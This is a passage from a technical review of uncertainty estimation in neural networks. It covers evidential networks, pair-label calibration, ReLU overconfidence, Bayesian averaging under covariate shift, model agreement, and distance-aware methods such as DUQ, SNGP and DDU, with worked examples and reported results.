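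| Evidential, r = 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Evidential, r = 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Evidential, r = 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Reported uncertainty can rise with more data. If a fair coin is tossed once and lands heads, the observed share of heads is 1. With r = 0.01, the optimum is then Beta(101, 1), which has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.010. A million tosses would raise the standard deviation to 0.049. The single-toss case also describes a network that memorises one label for each training image.

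The theorem assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and training that finds the global minimum. Under those assumptions, it covers several popular methods, because Shen and colleagues showed that their losses are equivalent despite having different justifications. The early method of Sensoy and colleagues, which uses squared error, also has a fixed target, but there is no simple formula for that target.

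Shen and colleagues also found an error in the 2022 paper. Two of its proofs take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0, when it is −∞. One of the affected theorems, that a small enough penalty still leaves a single point as the optimum, is false for every positive r. The other, that a large penalty prevents convergence to the true probability, holds for all positive values of r, not just large ones.

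Bengs and colleagues noted that the penalty would have to shrink as data accumulate. In the coin problem, r = 1/D gives exactly the Bayesian posterior, but they object that someone outside the network then controls its uncertainty. The rule also fails once inputs differ. If three of a million training photographs show okapis, r = 1/D gives the network a million observations' worth of evidence about them. Posterior networks are meant to fix this by estimating how many training examples lie near each input, but Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for these networks on real images.

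### Experiments with different amounts of data

Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size and measured the mutual information on held-out data. Accuracy improved, but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with the penalty weight, although the label noise stayed the same. Both results match the formula.

The coin simulations of Bengs and colleagues are harder to interpret. They computed the best second-order distribution for 10 to 100,000 tosses, using squared error, and measured its entropy in bits on a grid where the uniform distribution has an entropy of 9.967. With r = 0.00001, the entropy was zero at every size. With r = 1 and a fair coin, it fell steadily from 9.615 to 3.215. But the penalty in the paper applies to every example, which should keep the entropy nearly constant when r = 1. The reported values fit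 a penalty counted once for the whole data set, which is equivalent to dividing r by D. If so, the table shows roughly how a Bayesian method behaves and isn't evidence that uncertainty can shrink under a fixed penalty per example.

Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential networks with what they call a reference distribution. To measure it, they retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh data sets of the same size and recorded how much its prediction varied at each input. This distribution includes the variation from having a limited sample but leaves out any error that all the retrained networks share, so it doesn't fully measure epistemic uncertainty.

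Their task had one input, between 0 and 0.5, and two classes. The probability of one class rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back again. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples:

- Without a penalty, networks that averaged the loss over Q reported almost no uncertainty at any size. In a longer test with 1,000 examples, a and b were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.
- With r = 0.01, the reported ranges were wider but differed substantially from the reference, especially at inputs beyond the training range.
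- Networks that averaged p before taking the loss gave very different widths when retrained on the same data from new initial weights.

None of the penalty weights tried, from 0 to 0.5, brought the reported distributions close to the reference. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as a budget, where r fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples and the network can only distribute it among them. Their theorem about regularized losses is fairly weak because it establishes only that some penalty weight gives the wrong distribution at some input. The experiments and the exact formula are better evidence against the method.

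### Can the scores still be useful?

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, and Jürgens and colleagues think this is probably why evidential methods do well at it. Shen and colleagues go further and describe the methods as out-of-distribution detectors. They say training pushes the evidence toward a large fixed number on familiar inputs, and that some methods also push it down on a collection of unfamiliar ones. A 2020 detector from Liu and colleagues does nearly the same with the sum of a classifier's exponentiated raw scores.

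Their tests on CIFAR-10 support this reading. Detection of images from four other sources generally improved as r fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. At r = 0.0001, the training target for total evidence is about 10,000 for every familiar image. This target does not measure how much the network has learned, but a high target apparently makes unfamiliar images easier to separate from familiar ones.

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) accept the criticism but still use the method in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, a study of clicks on search results. In their model, the probability of a click is the probability that the user looks at a position times the probability that the result there is attractive. They fit a Beta distribution to each factor. They show that collapsing each distribution to a single point would maximise the likelihood of the clicks, but they use the distributions as a heuristic,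 citing Meinert and colleagues' argument that evidential outputs are a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty. An entropy bonus and early stopping can keep the distributions from collapsing.

On simulated clicks for two search collections, their best version predicted held-out clicks better than a model with single probabilities. Its distributions for the five positions also centred on the true values. This is good evidence for the centres, but the widths are less certain because the researchers had no standard test for them and judged them by inspecting plots. Early stopping is also a questionable way to set a width, since the width then depends on how long the model is trained.

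### Why one label per input is not enough

Changing the loss does not seem to solve this problem. In ordinary classification, the log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) defined second-order scoring rules to ask whether any loss does the same for reported uncertainty, and concluded that there seems to be none.

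A short calculation shows the obstacle. Suppose a learner's actual beliefs about p follow the distribution Q, with mean p̄, and it reports some distribution R. If L(R, y) is the loss when the label turns out to be y, the learner expects a loss of

p̄ · L(R, A) + (1 − p̄) · L(R, B).

The expected loss depends on the learner's belief Q only through its mean, p̄. A learner who is certain that a coin is fair and one who considers every bias equally likely both have p̄ = 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. No loss function can therefore make honest reporting the uniquely best choice for each of them.

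The argument applies to losses that compare a report with one label at a time. A Bayesian can still compute a posterior from single labels, because the prior and the model supply the missing information. Distillation also avoids the problem, because the student learns from other networks' predictions instead of labels. Shen and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the data, and then trained one network to reproduce the distribution of their predictions. That network's epistemic uncertainty did fall with more data, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and the network's own mistakes.

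The method requires 100 training runs, and the student can learn only the uncertainty that appears as disagreement among its teachers. The 80% subsets also overlap heavily, so the variance of a simple average across them is only a quarter of its variance across fresh, full-size data sets. The estimated uncertainty could therefore be too low even if its trend is right.

### Learning from pairs of labels

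Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, measure epistemic uncertainty from the data by training a network to predict two independent labels for the same input, showing it the first label before it predicts the second. The first label helps only if the network hasn't already learned the true probabilities, so the amount by which it changes the second prediction measures the network's epistemic uncertainty.

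Suppose a factory stamps its fair coins and leaves unstamped a second group, whose probabilities of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A network's only input is whether a coin has a stamp. If the training data has one toss per coin, about half the results are heads in both groups, so the network learns to assign both the same single probability of heads, 0.5. With two tosses per coin, the groups can be told apart, because the two results match about half the time for stamped coins and about two-thirds of the time for unstamped ones.

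| | Two heads | One of each | Two tails | Heads again after a first head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped, all fair | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unstamped, bias unknown | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The ordinary log loss now rewards reporting the difference. For unstamped coins, predicting the two tosses as if they were independent costs 1.386 nats per pair, while the correct prediction costs 1.330. The pair probabilities also give the variance of the bias directly:

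variance of p = P(two heads) − P(heads)²

This variance is 0 for the stamped coins and 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 for the others. If the network's input also included a dent that revealed each coin's bias, the variance would fall to 0, as a measure of missing knowledge should.

Johnson and colleagues proved that a network that accurately predicts pairs of labels for the same input is second-order calibrated, meaning that among all inputs that receive the same output, the reported mean and covariance match those of the true probabilities. The reported variance therefore includes errors that an ensemble misses. For example, if several classifiers all give "cat" a probability of 0.5 for every clear picture of a cat or a dog, their disagreement is zero. But two people labelling the same picture would always agree, so both would say "cat" for half the pictures. Subtracting the squared mean gives a variance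 of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, which is the largest possible value, and all the uncertainty is epistemic. This variance is the squared-error counterpart of the missed information in the reducible loss.

Two labels determine only the mean and variance. Suppose half the unstamped coins had a bias of 0.211 and half had 0.789. Pairs and triples of tosses would look exactly as they do with evenly spread biases. Four tosses would distinguish the two cases, since four heads in a row would have a probability of 0.194 instead of 0.200. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalised the idea from two to k independent labels per input. A higher-order calibrated predictor correctly predicts the full distribution of true probabilities among inputs that share an output, and more labels per input allow a closer approximation to it. The paper's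 guarantee needs no assumptions about the data distribution, and one can use the same labels to test an existing ensemble or Bayesian model.

These guarantees hold on average over groups of inputs from the distribution that supplied the labels, not for each individual input or for out-of-distribution inputs. The labels must also be independent. If the second annotator copies the first, the labels agree too often and the method overstates epistemic uncertainty. Labelling the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 twice would take 100,000 labels, which is affordable. Independent second labels are harder to get for language models, because most long passages on the web appear with only one continuation and there is no way to obtain another independent one.

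### Models whose epistemic term vanishes

Latent-variable models use a single label per input and represent uncertainty inside the model. In *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) give a network two random inputs in addition to the ordinary one. The variable Z selects a hypothesis about how the data arise, and ε supplies the noise within that hypothesis. They define epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the output and Z. A deep ensemble is a special case in which Z selects the ensemble member.

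Guilhoto and colleagues prove that this mutual information goes to zero as D grows, provided that the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values. An evidential network with a fixed penalty lacks this property. But the result follows largely from the assumptions, since hypotheses that all converge to the truth must eventually agree. The theorem does not establish how fast the uncertainty should fall or whether its level is right for a given D. For unfamiliar inputs, they say only that the uncertainty can remain large.

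Mutual information is useful for choosing new training examples because it detects disagreements between hypotheses that comparing their means and variances would miss. For example, one hypothesis might predict a value near −1 or near 1, while another predicts a single broad peak at 0 with the same variance. On three test problems with several likely outcomes per input, an approximation to mutual information matched or beat every alternative that Guilhoto and colleagues tried.

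If the model can't represent the true process, its hypotheses can still converge on a wrong answer, as with the straight line fitted to y = x². Two independent measurements at x = 1 would reveal the error. Each lies 0.25 above the line on average, so the product of the two deviations averages 0.0625, the square of the line's error.

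## Why networks can be confident far from their training data

A network trained on pairs of labels can estimate its own errors, but only on inputs from the training distribution. For other inputs, the training data may contain no relevant information, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. The network's uncertainty on those inputs comes mostly from its architecture, its prior and its training settings.

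### What more data of the same kind leaves open

Take a linear model with two inputs, y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus noise, and suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. Like the weight on a pixel that is always black, θ₂ then keeps its prior distribution however large D is. If the noise variance, the prior variances and the average of x₁² are all 1, the posterior variance of the prediction after D examples is

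x₁²/(D + 1) + x₂².

| Test input (x₁, x₂) | Variance, D = 99 | Variance, D = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| (3, 0) | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.2501 |

If x₁ rarely reaches 3 in training, the last two rows are both out-of-distribution. Uncertainty at (3, 0) is nine times as high as at (1, 0), but it falls just as fast. At (1, 0.5), uncertainty hardly falls, although this input is closer to the training data than (3, 0) is. Khorasani and colleagues' claim that the type of shift matters more than its size is therefore true in this model.

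The fall at (3, 0) is justified only if the relationship is linear beyond the training range. A neural network can represent functions that bend there, so the data don't determine how it extrapolates.

### How ReLU networks become certain

A network of ReLU units extrapolates in straight lines. The units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that in almost every direction, confidence approaches 1 far enough from the data:

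1. Multiply an input x by a growing factor t, so that it moves outward along a straight line.
2. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The line therefore can't leave a region and come back to it.
3. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there.
4. In this last region, each class has a raw score of the form at + b. The class with the largest a pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to t.
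5. The softmax function turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

If two classes have scores of 2t + 1 and 1.5t + 3, the first gets a probability of 0.5 at t = 4, 0.95 at t = 10 and 0.9997 at t = 20. The argument assumes only that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, which is very likely in a trained network, and it holds for any number of training examples. Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides all the raw scores by one constant, which only slows the approach to certainty.

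The theorem applies to each member of an ensemble separately, so it doesn't determine whether the members will agree. In an ensemble of five, disagreement approaches 0.673 nats if three members become certain of class A and two of class B, but approaches zero if all five become certain of A. Fellaji and Pennerath found networks whose disagreement was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

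Pixel values have a limited range, so an image can't move outward forever, but Hein and colleagues found that it often doesn't have to move far before a network becomes confident. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

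They also trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including the image near each one that produced the highest confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, this lowered average confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 26%. But confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images but show other classes.

### A partial Bayesian remedy

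A network whose raw scores depend on distance from the training examples can avoid this runaway confidence, but a distribution over the weights also helps. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. The averaged prediction is approximately the one that a single network would make with the logit

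z = (average logit) / √(1 + πV/8),

where V is the variance of the logit. Far from the data, the average logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to t, so z approaches a limit. If the two are equal, z approaches 1.6 and confidence approaches 0.83 instead of 1.

This limit depends on the width of the posterior. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the average logit, confidence approaches 0.9999999. Under the classical law, 100 times as much data would make the posterior ten times narrower. The remedy could therefore become less effective as D grows, except in directions that the data don't constrain.

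Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below 1. They then tested Laplace approximations on ordinary image classifiers with more than two classes. The table gives average confidence. For the random noise images, they multiplied the pixel values by 2,000.

| Training set | Test images | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
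|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 99.2% | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |

The paper concludes that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the training data, but the last-layer version remained almost certain about noise when trained on digits. Some of the success on noise comes from tuning, because the researchers chose the prior's width partly to make predictions uncertain on a validation set of random noise. Confidence fell on house numbers, but also on CIFAR-10 images. The score for telling the two apart rose only from 0.958 to 0.964 with the last-layer version and dropped to 0.948 with the all-layer version.

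### When Bayesian averaging makes predictions worse

A wide posterior can also do harm. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo do badly on corrupted images. Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes, but the true label probabilities for each input stay the same.

The pixels near the border of an MNIST image are always black, so the weights attached to them keep their prior distribution too. Suppose 100 border pixels feed into one hidden unit, and each weight has a prior variance of 1/100, the value used for the Gaussian prior in the MNIST experiments. If a corruption sets all 100 pixels to 1, their total contribution to the unit has a standard deviation of 1 across posterior samples.

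Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights and usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay shrinks any weight that doesn't help fit the data, so the border weights end up near zero and the corrupted pixels have little effect on the network's output.

Averaging over posterior samples would cancel these random errors in a linear model, but not in a ReLU network. Suppose the digit contributes −1 to a unit, so the unit outputs 0 without the corruption. If the corrupted border pixels add 2 in half the samples and subtract 2 in the other half, the unit's input is 1 or −3 and its output is 1 or 0. The average output is then 0.5 instead of 0, even though the border pixels' contributions sum to zero.

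The uncertainty is real because the training images don't rule out that border pixels matter a great deal. The averaged prediction is poor because the prior gives border pixels no less importance than central ones. Someone who knows that a bright corner doesn't turn a 3 into an 8 would use a different prior.

On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian ResNet-20 was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although the Bayesian network had been more than 5 points better on clean images. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian versions were nearly 20 points less accurate than ordinary ones. On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian version did no better than chance, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

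The problem extends to any direction in which the training inputs never vary. If two pixels are always equal, for example, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not their difference. Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the ordinary one. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

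They then narrowed the first layer's prior in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, though they still did worse than a single ordinary network on one CIFAR-10 corruption, a change in contrast. The new prior reduces uncertainty by encoding the assumption that these directions don't matter, without any new labels to support it. Weight decay has the same effect in a deep ensemble. Without it, each member's border weights would stay at their random starting values, and the members could disagree about a corrupted border however many clean digits they were trained on.

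### Calibration under growing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 types of corruption, each at five intensities, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. Every method's accuracy and calibration got worse as corruption increased. The table gives the median expected calibration error across the corrupted test sets, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

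| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble, M = 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

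Temperature scaling worked well on mild corruptions but much less well on severe ones, because the constant that suits clean images is wrong for damaged ones. Treating only the last layer as Bayesian barely helped, so the guarantee Kristiadi and colleagues proved for inputs very far from the training data doesn't ensure calibration on moderately damaged images.

Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in each layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, to check whether ensembles did better just because they had more parameters. The larger networks were no better calibrated at medium or high levels of corruption. These were small convolutional networks trained from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

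### Agreement as an estimate of accuracy

Measuring calibration requires labels from the new distribution. Counting how often two networks choose the same class doesn't. This agreement depends only on the networks' top choices, unlike the entropy-based disagreement. Two networks agree when both are right and when both make the same mistake, so

agreement = average accuracy + (share with the same mistake) − ½ (share where exactly one is right).

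Agreement therefore equals accuracy when the last two terms cancel. The table shows how this can fail, using invented counts for 100 images.

| | Both right | Exactly one right | Same mistake | Different mistakes | Average accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 85% |
| Shifted images | 40 | 10 | 45 | 5 | 45% | 85% |

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between networks is often informative anyway. They compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifted datasets. On many of these, a network's accuracy on the shifted data was a linear function of its accuracy on familiar data, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1. On those datasets, agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line, even when the two networks had different architectures. For other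 models, such as random forests, the two lines didn't match.

One can therefore fit the line to agreement on unlabelled images and use it to predict accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the agreement line predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on clean images will have 88.3% accuracy on foggy ones. The line fitted to actual accuracies predicts 87.4%. Using agreement directly to estimate accuracy was less reliable, with average errors of 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points across ten shifts.

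Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points where the pattern holds, but their results include an error of 3.9 points on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. On tissue scans from different hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely, and the errors were about 5 points. Agreement can be measured without labels, so a poor fit for agreement is a usable warning that the estimate may be wrong. A good fit is encouraging but doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, because the link between the two lines is empirical. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that this earlier work gives no conditions under which independently trained models will agree at all.

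Agreement can rank models correctly even when they are badly calibrated. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, agreement had a rank correlation with performance of 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet classes, and 0.979 on microscope images of cells, although calibration failed on both. Such a ranking identifies the better models but doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

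With a pretrained model, there may be no independently trained copy to compare. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) instead tests a single model that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts labels for new rows. The method briefly fine-tunes the model to change its initial predictions on a new batch while still predicting the labels of familiar examples correctly. These goals conflict when the new inputs are familiar but barely interact when the inputs have shifted, so the model can then change its predictions without losing accuracy on the familiar examples. This freedom resembles the posterior width in directions that the training data don't constrain. It can reveal that a batch has shifted, but a prediction that the data don't constrain may still be correct.

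### When disagreement stays wide

Disagreement between models can stay large at any dataset size D if the new inputs vary in directions that the training inputs didn't and nothing else fixes the weights for those directions. A Bayesian posterior with a broad prior leaves these weights free to vary. In an ensemble, they vary only if the members keep their different random initial weights in those directions, which weight decay tends to prevent.

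When shifted inputs mostly vary in ways the training data cover, networks disagree less on them as they disagree less in distribution. On the line relating disagreement on clean and foggy images, if the share of clean images on which two networks' top choices differ falls from 10% to 3%, the share of foggy images falls from 19% to 8%. Accuracy follows nearly the same line, so the growing agreement here mostly reflects growing accuracy.

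Ensemble members can agree without support from the training data if they all fill a gap in it in the same way. Shared weight decay or a shared pretrained model can cause this. For example, if several copies of one model are fine-tuned on daytime photographs, they may all keep the original model's response to night scenes and agree about them whether or not that response is right.

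## Single networks that measure distance from the training data

Measuring how far an input lies from the training examples is a more direct check than agreement between models, and it takes only one network. Researchers usually measure this distance between features, the numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. An input whose features are far from those of all the training examples should get high epistemic uncertainty. The check fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse.

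### What feature collapse does to a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process shows how much damage this can do. It estimates an unknown function from noisy observations, using a similarity k that is 1 for two inputs with identical features and falls toward 0 as the features move apart. Suppose the function has a prior variance of 1 everywhere and each observation has a noise variance of s. After D observations at one location in feature space, the variance there is s/(D + s). At a second location, whose similarity to the first is k,

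variance = 1 − k² · D/(D + s),

which approaches 1 − k² as D grows. The table uses s = 1.

| | D = 9 | D = 99 | D = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Different input with the same features (k = 1) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Different input with distinct features (k = 0.5) | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.750 |

If a night scene has the same features as daytime scenes, more daytime photographs make the model more certain about the night scene too. If the features stay distinct, with k = 0.5, its variance for the night scene never falls below 0.75.

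The user can change that limit without changing the data. In the usual formula, k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the features and ℓ is a length scale that the user can set. If k is 0.5, doubling ℓ raises it to 0.84 and lowers the limit from 0.75 to 0.29.

Ordinary training does little to prevent collapse. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both usually within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. A classifier can ignore x₂ without losing accuracy, but then it can't distinguish (1, 1000) from (1, 0). If x₂ is a medical measurement, the network should flag a value of 1,000. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The labels alone aren't enough to determine which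 case applies.

A Gaussian process on top of an ordinary network has the same problem. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) showed that such a model was certain far from the training points on the two-moons dataset.

### DUQ: distance to a class centroid

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax layer with one reference point, or centroid, per class:

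1. The network turns an image x into features f(x).
2. For each class c, a learned matrix W_c converts the features into n numbers.
3. The method compares these numbers with the centroid e_c, a running average for the training images of that class:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

The model predicts the class with the largest K_c, and uncertainty is high when that K_c is small. With σ = 0.1, the value used for CIFAR-10, K_c is 0.61 if each of the n numbers is off by 0.1 and 0.01 if each is off by 0.3.

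To discourage collapse, training adds the penalty λ(‖gradient‖² − 1)², where the gradient of ΣK_c with respect to the input measures how fast this sum changes as the pixels change. The penalty applies when the sum changes too slowly as well as too quickly. Penalizing only fast changes didn't work, because a network that gives every input the same output avoids that penalty.

The penalty doesn't guarantee that different inputs get different features. For example, the function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere but ignores x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and called their explanation of why the penalty helps speculative.

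The penalty helped DUQ in one of two image tests. When DUQ had to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the penalty raised its detection score from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary network scored 0.906 on detection and an ensemble of five scored 0.933. For telling clothing from digits, DUQ scored 0.948 without the penalty and at most 0.955 with it. Training DUQ with the penalty took about as long as training five ordinary networks, so DUQ was faster than the ensemble only at prediction time, by a factor of about four.

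DUQ is hard to train with many classes. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) reports that it did not converge on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and attributes this to noisy centroids. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same difficulty on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but attributes it to the gradient penalty. DUQ trained successfully in that study after the penalty was replaced and the settings were carefully tuned.

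Distance to a centroid also does not account for D. An image close to its centroid looks equally certain whether the class had ten training examples or ten thousand.

### SNGP: a bound on how far features can move

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, combines a Gaussian-process output layer with a limit on the weights of the earlier layers. The limit is meant to keep the features' distances within fixed multiples of the inputs' distances:

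L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

This is a two-sided Lipschitz, or bi-Lipschitz, bound. If L₁ is above zero, two different inputs can't have the same features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way, which would make familiar inputs look unfamiliar.

The bound relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, the block's outputs differ by between 1 − α and 1 + α times that distance. Spectral normalization controls α by shrinking any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor c. The bound weakens as blocks are added. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, two inputs one unit apart could end up between 0.001 and 58 units apart.

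The networks in the experiments lacked even this guarantee, which requires α below 1. Liu and colleagues set c = 6 for their image classifier because tighter limits on convolutional layers hurt accuracy. *probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, describes the features of residual networks with spectral normalization as only "approximately bi-Lipschitz". *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with a network that satisfies both bounds by construction.

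In the output layer, computing an exact Gaussian process would be too expensive for large D. SNGP approximates it by passing the features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random weights and fitting a Bayesian linear model to the results. For D training examples at one location, to which the network gives a class probability p, the variance of that class's raw score is about

1 / (1 + D · p(1 − p)).

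This variance has the earlier form s/(D + s), with s = 1/[p(1 − p)]. After 1,000 examples it is 0.004 if p = 0.5 but 0.09 if p = 0.99, because a label that the network already predicts with high probability is weak evidence about the exact score.

In principle, then, SNGP's uncertainty falls with D as a posterior variance should. But to train in small batches, the paper replaces the sum over all examples with a running average of per-batch sums. If applied as written, this average settles near the value for a single batch, so the variance would depend on the batch size, not D.

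SNGP nevertheless did well in Liu and colleagues' tests. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, so their scores aren't comparable with the other detection scores here. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, SNGP scored 0.990, an ensemble of ten networks 0.964 and an ordinary network 0.781. The weight limit alone gave 0.974 and the Gaussian process alone 0.976, so either part alone produced most of the gain. SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image and the ensemble 38. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SNGP's expected calibration error was 0.090, close to the ensemble's 0.087 and well below the ordinary network's 0.153.

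### Distance between pixels is not distance in meaning

The two-sided bound preserves whichever input distance it is defined on, and for spectral normalization that is the straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Making every pixel brighter by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 2.8 without changing the digit, while turning seven black pixels white moves it only 2.6 but may be enough to turn a 3 into an 8.

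Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually preserve meaningful distances, because the upper bound limits the network's response to trivial changes and the lower bound stops it from ignoring important ones. But both bounds apply equally to trivial and important changes of the same size. A network that must respond to every change in brightness or background also has a harder classification task, which may be why DUQ's penalty somewhat reduced its accuracy.

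### DDU: density of the training features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, simplified the approach. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalization. After training, it computes the mean and covariance of each class's features, which define one Gaussian per class. The weighted sum of these Gaussians gives a probability density at any point in feature space:

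q(z) = Σ (share of class c in the training data) · (density of class c's Gaussian at z)

Low density counts as epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax output estimates aleatoric uncertainty for familiar inputs. DUQ can't tell the two apart, because an ambiguous image halfway between two centroids is far from both and looks unfamiliar.

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helped in active learning. Mukhoti and colleagues selected training images from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one. A classifier trained on images selected with DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while one trained on images selected by softmax entropy never got much above 50%.

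DDU has no stronger guarantee against collapse than SNGP, and its limit on the weights, spectral normalization, helped less than one might expect. At distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, a large residual network scored 0.944 with softmax entropy, 0.961 with feature density, and 0.979 with feature density and spectral normalization. When CIFAR-100 replaced the house numbers, spectral normalization added only 0.004. DDU also did badly on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects that ImageNet classifiers tend to misidentify with confidence. It scored 0.59 and 0.63 with two residual networks, where 0.5 is chance, though ensembles of three did worse.

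Mukhoti and colleagues found that feature density rose when they trained on larger subsets of digits, as it should if low density indicates missing knowledge. But density doesn't measure the number of examples. Duplicating the whole training set would leave the class means unchanged and the covariances almost unchanged, so the rise must have come from different features or better-fitting Gaussians. Densities from different networks also aren't comparable, because doubling each of 512 features divides the density by 2⁵¹² without changing how the inputs rank.

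### Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting mistakes

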